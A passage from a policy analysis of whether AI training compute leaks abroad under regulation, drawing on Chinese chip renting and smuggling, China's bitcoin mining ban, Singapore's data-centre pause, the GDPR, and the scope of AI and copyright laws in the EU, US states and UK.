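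Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented in foreign data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between the data centres and China. That is a poor reason, since engineers can supervise a run from another continent. Having the chips spread in small lots across many sites would be a more serious obstacle.

### What stayed in China

DeepSeek trained its models in China, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. It had less need to go abroad because it had built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect, much like a driver who bought a compliant car before a low-emission zone opened. A team of Huawei engineers also worked at its headquarters in Hangzhou to help it use Chinese chips.

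China's own data rules also kept some training in the country. Companies may not send private data abroad, so training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's records has to happen in China. Companies were also using more Chinese chips for inference, which is less demanding than training.

Smuggled chips let other companies keep training at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the computing power in China. A study of training abroad alone would miss this response to the restrictions.

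In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to remote access, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. How Chinese companies respond gives some idea of what they would have done if they had never been able to rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, cites sources who said Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. If Tencent lost access to Nvidia chips completely, most of that budget would go to Chinese suppliers. But Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

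The start-ups seem to have fewer alternatives. Moonshot warned that without foreign computing power, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, another developer, had already fallen behind schedule. Cornelißen also mentions new obstacles to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), so the loss of chips may not explain all of the delay.

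Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes how some companies tried to rent more chips before the rule arrived by approaching data-centre operators about reserving capacity. A count of rented chips just before November 2026 could therefore exaggerate the number that Chinese companies normally use. French car buyers also acted early, but they switched to cars that the coming rule would allow.

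Nobody can calculate a useful leakage rate from these figures. The rate would be the extra training abroad divided by the training that the restrictions prevented in China. The extra training abroad is some unknown part of the million rented chips, and the training prevented depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Assuming the restrictions caused all the renting, the leakage rate for computing of every kind would be about 50% if they kept 2 million H100-equivalents out of China and about 20% if they kept out 5 million.

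### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Better data exist for Bitcoin mining. Mining computers make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the first machine to find an answer receives new bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Miners need cheap electricity and an internet connection but no large datasets or nearby customers, so they can move more easily than almost any other heavy user of computing power.

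In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. A nationwide ban followed in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the hash rate, the total computing power used for mining, from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools. Members of a pool combine their computing power and share the winnings.

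| Share of the world's hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The American share of the hash rate doubled from 17% in April to 35% in August, mostly because China's share dropped to zero. When one country's share disappears, every other country's share rises even if no machines move. The United States already had 31% of the hash rate outside China in April, so most of its increase is not evidence that machines moved there from China. Most of Kazakhstan's increase has the same explanation, since it already had 15% of the hash rate outside China in April.

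Changes in the total are more informative. According to the Cambridge centre, the world's hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021, then rose by 20% over July and August. If the total was 100 in May, when China had 44% of it, it fell to 62 and then rose to about 74. If China really had nothing left in August, the hash rate elsewhere had grown from 56 to 74. That is an increase of 18 against a loss of 44 in China, or a leakage rate of 41%.

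The August figure for China was almost certainly wrong. China's share jumped to 22% in September, and miners could hardly have rebuilt that much in a month while the government was tightening the ban. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept mining secretly and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. If China's true share was already 22% in August, it had lost only about 28 while the rest of the world had gained about 2, which would make the leakage rate 7%.

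Hidden mining has continued in China. In November 2025 Reuters, citing the data company Hashrate Index, reported that the country again had about 14% of the world's hash rate. In a low-emission zone without cameras or police checks, polluting vehicles that ignore the rule can similarly be mistaken for vehicles that have left.

The leakage rate also depends on when it is measured. By January 2022, the total hash rate was roughly a tenth higher than in May 2021. If the May 2021 total is set at 100, China's hash rate had fallen from 44 to about 23 and the rest of the world's had risen from 56 to about 87, which gives a leakage rate of around 150%. Many of the machines added outside China were new ones that miners would have bought anyway, since the price of bitcoin reached a record in November 2021. Nobody can observe how much mining outside China would have grown without the ban, so this figure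 is not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect.

China's ban on bitcoin mining gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. The network then paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day regardless of how many machines took part. When the hash rate fell by 38%, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 60% more bitcoins once the network had made its puzzles easier. Foreign miners could therefore replace Chinese ones without any machines leaving China. AI training has no fixed daily payout shared among developers, so a ban in one country would not automatically make training more profitable in another. A developer might still train more to win customers from a rival that had to stop.

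Moving the hardware was also easier than it would be for AI. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and can run in a shed with fans, whereas the newest AI chips need special racks and cooling. But Kazakhstan's grid could not supply all the miners who arrived, and the grid operator cut off miners' electricity during shortages in the winter of 2021–22. Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate fell by five percentage points between August 2021 and January 2022.

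### Singapore's pause and Johor

Singapore's restriction resembles a low-emission zone more closely, because it covered a small place with an obvious alternative nearby. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres. By 2020, data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but kept strict limits, and in July 2023 it chose four projects with a total of about 80 megawatts. Existing data centres stayed open throughout, so the rule affected where companies built next and did not force any computing to leave.

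Johor, the Malaysian state across a strait about a kilometre wide from Singapore, has far more land than Singapore. Data can travel between the two in a few thousandths of a second, so Johor can host even applications that must respond quickly to users in Singapore. The market-research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, although much of the 2024 capacity was still under construction or only planned.

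Earlier approvals in Singapore give a rough idea of how much of Johor's 1,300 megawatts the pause could have caused. Singapore's trade ministry reported that the government had approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, totalling 768 megawatts, in about five years. At that pace of about 150 megawatts a year, and after subtracting the 80 megawatts that the government allowed, the pause and the limits that followed would have prevented around 600 megawatts between the start of 2019 and the middle of 2023. If all those projects had moved to Johor at the same size, they would account for less than half of the 1,300 megawatts.

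The leakage rate could therefore be 100% or much lower. Some of the prevented projects may have gone to Indonesia or Thailand, and others may never have happened. The approvals also cover only state industrial land and might have sped up or slowed down after 2019. A proper estimate would require following the companies that wanted to build in Singapore and finding out what each did instead.

Cheaper land and power also drew computing to Johor, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The American chip restrictions brought Chinese customers too. A Johor cluster that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. Counting such a cluster as leakage from both Singapore's pause and the American restrictions would count its computers twice.

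Investment has continued long after the pause ended. Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres from 2021 to November 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 alone. The pause may have given Johor its start, because operators, builders and power companies that have completed one project can complete the next more easily, but it can hardly explain most of the investment in 2026, four years after it ended.

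### European firms after the GDPR

A restriction can also reduce computing without moving it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and requires them to delete data they no longer need. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to study how firms responded.

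Demirer and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare European firms with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Afterwards, European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Demirer and colleagues calculate that firms behaved as if the law had made data about 20% more expensive. Computing fell along with storage because firms mostly use the two together. For example, a company that keeps fewer customer records has less data to analyse.

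Firms could not easily avoid the GDPR by moving data to a server in Virginia, because the law protects people in the EU wherever a company keeps their data. Those that wanted to escape its costs had to use less personal data or give up European customers. They were like drivers who make fewer trips because every road has a toll.

This study doesn't give a leakage rate either. Suppose the law caused European firms to store 15% less data and their American competitors to store 15% more, because customers switched to the American firms. The study would show the same 26% gap, since 0.85 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.74. If both groups had started with the same amount of data, the leakage rate would be 100%. If the law had not affected how much American firms stored, the whole gap would be a reduction in Europe, with no leakage to those firms.

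A smaller bias in the opposite direction could make the law's effect look weaker than it was. Some American firms also have European customers and had to comply, so their storage may have fallen too. The records come from a single provider, so they can't by themselves show whether a firm moved some of its files to another provider or to its own servers.

Among these cases, the GDPR's requirements are the closest to those of an AI safety rule. It tells companies how to carry out an activity, as a rule on testing or documentation would, rather than banning the activity or withholding the equipment. But it affected thousands of ordinary firms, most of which could do without some of their data. A company whose whole business is training large models would fall behind its competitors if it responded to a training rule by training a bit less.

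### Companies that said they would leave

AI companies have often warned that regulation would drive them away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against sacrificing regulation to win an AI race, cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office later that year and signed the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI in 2025.

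Altman was talking about withdrawing a product. OpenAI trained its main models in the United States, so it had no large training runs in Europe to move. Headlines about an AI company "leaving Europe" can refer to its customers, its staff or its computers, and only moving the computers would be compute leakage.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a check on users' ages. Nothing in these events suggests that the order changed where OpenAI trained its models.

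Google withdrew a service for much longer in a dispute over copyright. In December 2014 it closed Google News in Spain because a new law would have made it pay publishers for showing extracts from their articles. The service returned in June 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate for themselves. Google News was easy to close because it carried no advertising in Spain and earned Google little directly. Google kept its search engine running there.

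Warnings about copyright and AI training are harder to check. In May 2025 Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior job at Meta, said that requiring artists' permission before training would kill the country's AI industry if no other country did the same. Parliament did not adopt such a requirement, so his prediction remains untested. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, so that warning was not tested either.

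These warnings resemble the answers of the German drivers who said they might drive around the zones, many of whom apparently did something else. Companies have more reason to exaggerate than drivers answering an insurer's survey, because a convincing threat may persuade a government to weaken its rule.

A company that threatens to leave and then stays was not necessarily bluffing, because the law may have changed in the meantime. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a bill that would make it pay for news. It stayed after the government amended the bill and Google signed deals with publishers. Lawmakers also changed the EU's AI Act between Sam Altman's warning that OpenAI might leave and the act's adoption. OpenAI might have left under the stricter draft, though its quick retreat from the warning makes that doubtful.

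Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that those rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is consistent with how rarely companies carry out their threats to leave. But his claim is stronger than the evidence from these cases, since nobody has shown that companies came to Europe because of its AI rules rather than its 450 million customers.

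### Training and safety rules

There is no documented case of a developer moving a training run abroad to escape an AI safety rule. The lack of cases is weak evidence that developers would not move, because few governments have given them a reason to. Executive Order 14110 lasted 15 months and required only reports, which American companies would have had to file wherever they trained.

The Chinese companies show that developers will train abroad when they have enough to gain. A company that needed the best chips could rent them in Malaysia, settle for a slower model, or have no model at all. A safety rule that banned training above a certain size could create a similar incentive if it applied only at home. Most of the rules that governments have proposed or passed would be a much smaller burden on a developer than losing access to Nvidia's chips was for Moonshot.

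## When training abroad escapes the rules

Chinese companies could train abroad because the American chip rules did not cover rented chips until November 2026. To escape an AI safety law, a developer has to find a similar gap in how the law defines whom it covers. The main AI laws passed so far define this by the company or its customers, so moving the computers makes little difference. But copyright law and some proposed bans on training depend partly on where the activity takes place, as a low-emission zone does.

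### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule. According to *Article 2 Scope*, it applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A company that trains in Texas therefore has the same duties as one that trains in Bavaria if both sell their models in France. Both must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

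The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must also test their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can dispute the presumption, and that the Commission can add other models to this category based on criteria such as their number of users or access to tools. Training the same model abroad would not keep a developer under the threshold, though training a smaller one could.

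These duties don't apply to a model that nobody offers in the EU. "Placing on the market" means making a model available there for the first time, and the definition of general-purpose models in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer therefore has no duties under these rules if it trains a model in the United States and uses it for its own research there, or if it trains one in Spain and sells it only to Americans. The Act may discourage developers from releasing products in Europe, but it gives them no reason to move their data centres elsewhere.

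A developer can't keep a model out of the EU just by not advertising it there, because a European firm could build an app on it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the guidelines treat the European firm as the model's provider, so the duties fall on a firm that may know little about how the model was trained. The Act also covers finished AI systems run from outside the EU if people in the EU use their output.

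The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. It did not change the clause on who must comply for general-purpose models.

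### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send these summaries even if they never release the model, a case that the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not cover.

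SB 53 doesn't define its geographical limits, so courts would have to. Californian courts presume that a state law does not cover conduct entirely outside the state. A Japanese developer with no staff or customers in California is therefore probably safe, but a San Francisco company that rents chips in Johor is not.

California may be able to regulate training abroad by developers that have customers in the state but no office there. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all those pigs live in other states. The decision suggests that a state can set conditions on how companies make a product elsewhere if they sell it in the state, and the same reasoning could apply to AI models trained abroad.

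New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A developer could have escaped it only by training elsewhere and keeping its model from New Yorkers. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to be independently audited every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This duty falls on the developer, so moving its chips to Dubai should not remove it.

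### Copyright

Copyright law is different because each country's law covers copying within its own territory. A developer usually copies texts or images onto its computers before training on them. If it does so in Virginia, American law governs the copying, even if the images are by a photographer who lives in London. Britain allows copying for data analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, while Japan and Singapore also allow it for commercial purposes. A developer worried about British copyright could therefore gain by training in either country.

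Getty Images, a photo agency, ran into this limit when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Stability had used Amazon's computers in the United States. The case shows that training abroad can protect a developer, but it is not evidence of compute leakage, because nothing suggests that Stability chose those computers to avoid British copyright law.

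Getty then relied on a rule that seems designed to stop companies from avoiding copyright law by training abroad. In British law, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. The High Court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as model weights, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not contain or store Getty's pictures. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

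A week after the High Court's decision, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced them closely in response to simple prompts, and the court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies. It held OpenAI responsible for both these copies and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was not final.

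The Munich reasoning would make training abroad much less useful. If the weights contain a protected song, copying or running them in Germany can infringe copyright even if all the training took place in Iowa. The Munich and High Court decisions also rest on different evidence, since OpenAI's models reproduced whole lyrics, while the High Court accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no pictures. A developer that trains abroad and prevents its model from memorising works might avoid liability in both countries.

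The AI Act is meant to solve the problem by requiring developers to have a copyright policy that respects a rights holder's decision to reserve works from commercial data mining. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by using lower standards elsewhere. Recitals guide judges but do not create duties by themselves. If courts follow this one, the Commission could fine a developer for an inadequate policy, but copying in Virginia still would not infringe German copyright, so a songwriter could not sue over it under German law.

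### Bills that would restrict training itself

A law that stopped large training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than one that required documents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Any company that builds or sells such systems would then need a charter from the department.

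An American company could not easily avoid the bill by renting chips in Malaysia. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. A company that paid from its California office for a training run abroad would be funding the system, and would possess it once it brought the weights back to the United States.

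In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued before the bill's text, sponsors Sanders and Casar also proposed penalties for trying to circumvent the bans and pauses: up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

A foreign subsidiary that used its own staff and money would be a harder case. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the summary's phrase "no person or entity" may not be clear enough. The subsidiary would still need a charter to sell its model to Americans after the pause. For developers with no American ties, the summary relies on treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

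The 10²⁵ threshold would also make foreign runs harder to detect. Under the earlier assumptions about training times, a 100-megawatt data centre could complete a run of that size in less than two days, and the roughly 2,400 chips that four Chinese engineers rented in Kuala Lumpur could do it in about three months. A higher threshold would leave more models unregulated, but few foreign sites could carry out the runs it still covered.

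Whether developers move training abroad also depends on how long they expect the pause to last. A new data centre usually takes two years or more to build, so building one abroad makes no sense for avoiding a six-month pause but could for a five-year one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

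A British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI is more closely tied to territory. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". It would require companies that supply AI computing power in the country to record who uses it and for what purpose. An individual who developed a banned system could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

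A fine based on worldwide turnover may still cover only conduct in one country. British criminal law normally covers acts committed in Britain, so a company that trained a model in Norway with Norwegian staff might commit no offence. If its engineers directed the training from London, prosecutors could argue that the development took place there.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. Such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and the government will not back this one (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

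The closest American equivalent to a low-emission zone is a proposed restriction on building data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. Existing sites could continue to train models, so the immediate effect would be on where developers built next, as with Singapore's pause. To deter them from building abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws.

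### Data centres with American owners

A government can also regulate training abroad through the company that runs the data centre. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory (the territorial principle) and the conduct of its own citizens and companies elsewhere (the nationality principle). If Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden, Sweden can regulate it, and so can the United States, because Microsoft is an American company.

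Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, tried to find out how much computing this second principle could cover. They recorded who operated each of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
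|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Operator from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because theirs are larger. They account for three quarters of the investment for which Richardson and colleagues could identify an operator. Their true share of investment in the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the remaining projects. China is underrepresented because it publishes little about its data centres.

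According to Epoch AI, only about 10% of the world's AI cluster performance was outside the United States and China in May 2025. If American companies run half of that, the US government has a legal claim over roughly 80% of the world total, counting clusters on US soil. A developer looking for a large cluster outside China and beyond American control would have to find it in the remaining 5%.

A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues point out. The host country may order the operator to do the opposite, and the operator may not know what its customers are computing. Richardson and colleagues count any company that runs the site or provides cloud services as an operator, and their list of American operators includes Equinix, whose main business is renting out space for customers' own machines. A landlord like this can cut off the power but can't easily tell a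 training run from any other heavy use.

A government can extend its reach abroad by changing a law, as the United States did with stored emails. In 2013 an American court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not apply to data abroad. Storing the emails abroad had kept them out of reach only because of how Congress had worded that law, and in March 2018 Congress changed it so that American providers must produce data they control wherever they store it.

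American policy briefly moved in this direction for AI training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a duty on American companies to report large foreign computing jobs at data centres they own, so that nobody could carry out a large run unnoticed. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. A government needs to know about a run before it can apply any other rule to it, though reporting alone would not have stopped one.

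American companies may come to own more data centres abroad. A bill that the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) described in May would speed up exports of AI technology to allies for trusted American companies that meet security and ownership standards. If it passed, a developer moving abroad to avoid an American training rule would find more chips there, but more of them would be in data centres run by companies the US government can regulate.

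### One standard, a European version or no product

A developer that can't avoid the rules by training abroad has choices similar to those of a driver who can't go around a low-emission zone. It can meet the strictest standard everywhere, as a driver might buy a cleaner car and use it in the countryside too. It can make a special version for the regulated market, like the Mexico City households that kept a second car for certain days. Or it can withhold the product from that market, as a driver might stop visiting the centre.

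The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the first response the "Brussels effect". A company adopts an EU rule worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and running two versions costs more than applying the rule everywhere. Her theory also requires that the company can't escape the rule by moving. Rules about customers meet that condition because the EU's 450 million people stay there even if a chatbot company moves abroad.

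By the earlier estimates, a second training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about $100 million worth of computing time, and nobody would train a separate European model at that price to save $1.6 million in compliance costs. But a developer can cheaply switch off a feature or block certain answers for European users, so rules on training should spread further beyond Europe than rules on what users see.

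The best-known evidence of compliance is the list of companies that signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe, but must show compliance some other way. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

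A signature doesn't prove that the EU changed how a company trains its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies including Meta had already promised to publish safety frameworks and assess severe risks, and some had done so before that. Part of their current practice would exist without the EU, just as most of the growth in clean cars in France would have happened without low-emission zones. Better evidence would be a test that a developer introduced for the EU and also applied to models it never sold there.

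Privacy law gives examples of both worldwide and regional responses. When the GDPR took effect, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook had recently decided to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America outside the GDPR by transferring their contracts from its Irish company to its American one, which didn't require moving any servers. A large AI developer could likewise change which of its companies supplies a model, but this would not help it avoid the AI Act if the customers were in Europe.

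Meta has used regional versions for AI as well. In March 2025 it launched its assistant in Europe with text chat only, long after Americans got a version that could also create images. It also withheld its Llama models that could interpret images, whose licence from September 2024 gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation and complained mainly about the use of personal data for training.

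Other decisions to withhold products had little to do with AI law. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025 because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Attributing every missing feature to the AI Act would exaggerate its influence.

Neither Meta nor Apple appears to have moved any training because of these rules. Instead, Europeans got some features later or not at all. The leakage rate for training compute would be undefined in such a case, because the amount of training neither falls inside the EU nor rises outside it.

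### Competition between governments

Governments may weaken their rules because they fear that developers will move abroad, even if few do. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to compete with each other, while companies try to influence those rules for their own benefit. A mayor can face similar pressure over a low-emission zone when shopkeepers warn that customers will drive to the next town.

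A simple inequality describes the temptation. Suppose hosting a developer's data centres is worth *V* a year to a country, weaker rules raise the chance of attracting them by *p*, and those rules cause extra expected harm *H* within the country. A government that considers only its own interests weakens its rules when

*p* × *V* > *H*.

If *V* is $200 million, *p* is 5% and *H* is $6 million, the government expects to gain $10 million and lose $6 million, so it weakens the rules. It ignores any harm to other countries, and its $10 million gain comes at the expense of the country that would otherwise have hosted the data centres. If every government does the same, each ends up with about as many data centres as before and weaker rules than it wanted.

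The argument depends heavily on *p*. If a rule covers everyone who sells in a country, weakening it does not attract data centres, because developers there and abroad have the same duties. If a rule does depend on location but is cheap to follow, *p* is probably small, because complying costs little compared with a few weeks' delay. For a ban on large training runs, *p* could be high. Competition should therefore do more to prevent bans than to weaken rules on testing and documentation.

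However, governments act on what they believe *p* to be, and developers have reason to exaggerate *p*. Nobody can easily show that a threat to leave weakened a particular rule, because the government may have had other reasons to weaken it. The EU presented the Digital Omnibus partly as help for European competitiveness, but it also needed more time because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

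American states have so far made their laws more alike. New York brought its law closer to California's by dropping some stricter provisions, and Illinois then added audits that California doesn't require. If states were mainly competing to attract developers, Illinois would have had a reason to demand less than California. It lost little by demanding more, because developers can't avoid such duties just by building their data centres in Indiana. Lancieri expects groups of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules too, though he thinks high stakes and different interests will push many countries towards isolation.

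Weaker rules are not always worse. A rule that requires hundreds of pages nobody reads does little for safety, so *H* is close to zero and a country loses almost nothing by dropping it. Competition can then remove a useless cost. But *H* may be low only because most of the harm would fall on other countries, and a government deciding alone has little reason to check whether that is why.

Much of the American debate is about China catching up rather than training moving abroad. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues against a moratorium on the grounds that China is not slowing down. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump described AI as a race that the United States was leading. If the United States paused and Chinese developers trained only as much as they would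 have anyway, the leakage rate would be zero, but China would still catch up.

The heads of two leading AI companies seem to share this worry. In the findings of his data-centre bill, Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Even a law that kept every American training run under American rules would not meet their condition, because it depends on what rivals do.

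## Where the harm falls after displacement

A leakage rate measures activity, such as kilometres driven or calculations performed, but governments restrict an activity because of the harm it does. AI training causes some harms that depend on where they occur and others that don't. A tonne of soot does more damage beside a block of flats than beside a field, so moving it can help people even if the total stays the same, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from.

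### The same exhaust in different places

Defra's *Air quality appraisal*, the British environment department's guidance for officials, values the damage from a tonne of PM2.5 from road traffic at £648,110 in central London, £253,612 in the inner part of a large conurbation and £49,192 in the countryside. By these estimates, a tonne emitted in the countryside does about a thirteenth of the damage of a tonne emitted in central London. The values are very uncertain, and central London's could be anywhere from about £226,000 to £2 million, but the ratio between places hardly changes across that range.

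The old diesels that left French cities with low-emission zones probably went to places where fewer people breathe their fumes, but Garson and colleagues call the move "essentially without consequence" for greenhouse gases. Any health benefit depends on where the new owners drive, since a diesel registered in a village can still be driven into a town every working day.

Displacement can also move pollution to where it does more harm. In 2016 Paris closed 3.3 kilometres of a riverside expressway that about 40,000 vehicles used every day. The closure forced drivers to find another route, though unlike a low-emission zone it applied to clean and dirty vehicles alike. Because the road ran only eastwards, *Displacing Congestion* (Bou Sleiman, 2024) could compare eastbound traffic on the alternative roads with westbound traffic. Average eastbound speeds fell by about 17% both on nearby streets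 and on the southern ring road.

Few of the displaced drivers chose the ring road, but it was already congested, and each extra car there added more pollution than one in the centre. Bou Sleiman, Crifo and Schmutz (2021) noted in *Greener city centers, grayer peripheries?* that more people live around the ring road than near the closed section. Bou Sleiman estimates that the closure increased people's average exposure to nitrogen dioxide. Lower-income residents bore 70% of the cost of the pollution, and most of them lived outside the city whose mayor had closed the road. The pollution estimates rely on data from only two monitoring stations, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

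### Weighting leakage by harm

A simple formula combines the leakage rate with the harm done in each place. Let *D* be the activity that a rule removes inside its area, *L* the leakage rate, and *h*_in and *h*_out the harm that one unit of the activity does inside and outside. The rule prevents *D* × *h*_in of harm inside. It also causes *D* × *L* units of activity outside, each of which does *h*_out of harm. Therefore

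net change in harm = *D* × (*L* × *h*_out − *h*_in).

A negative result means the rule reduces total harm. Total harm is unchanged when the leakage rate *L* equals *h*_in ÷ *h*_out, and it rises when leakage is higher. The table shows three cases in which the rule removes 100 units of activity, each of which would have done 1 unit of harm inside.

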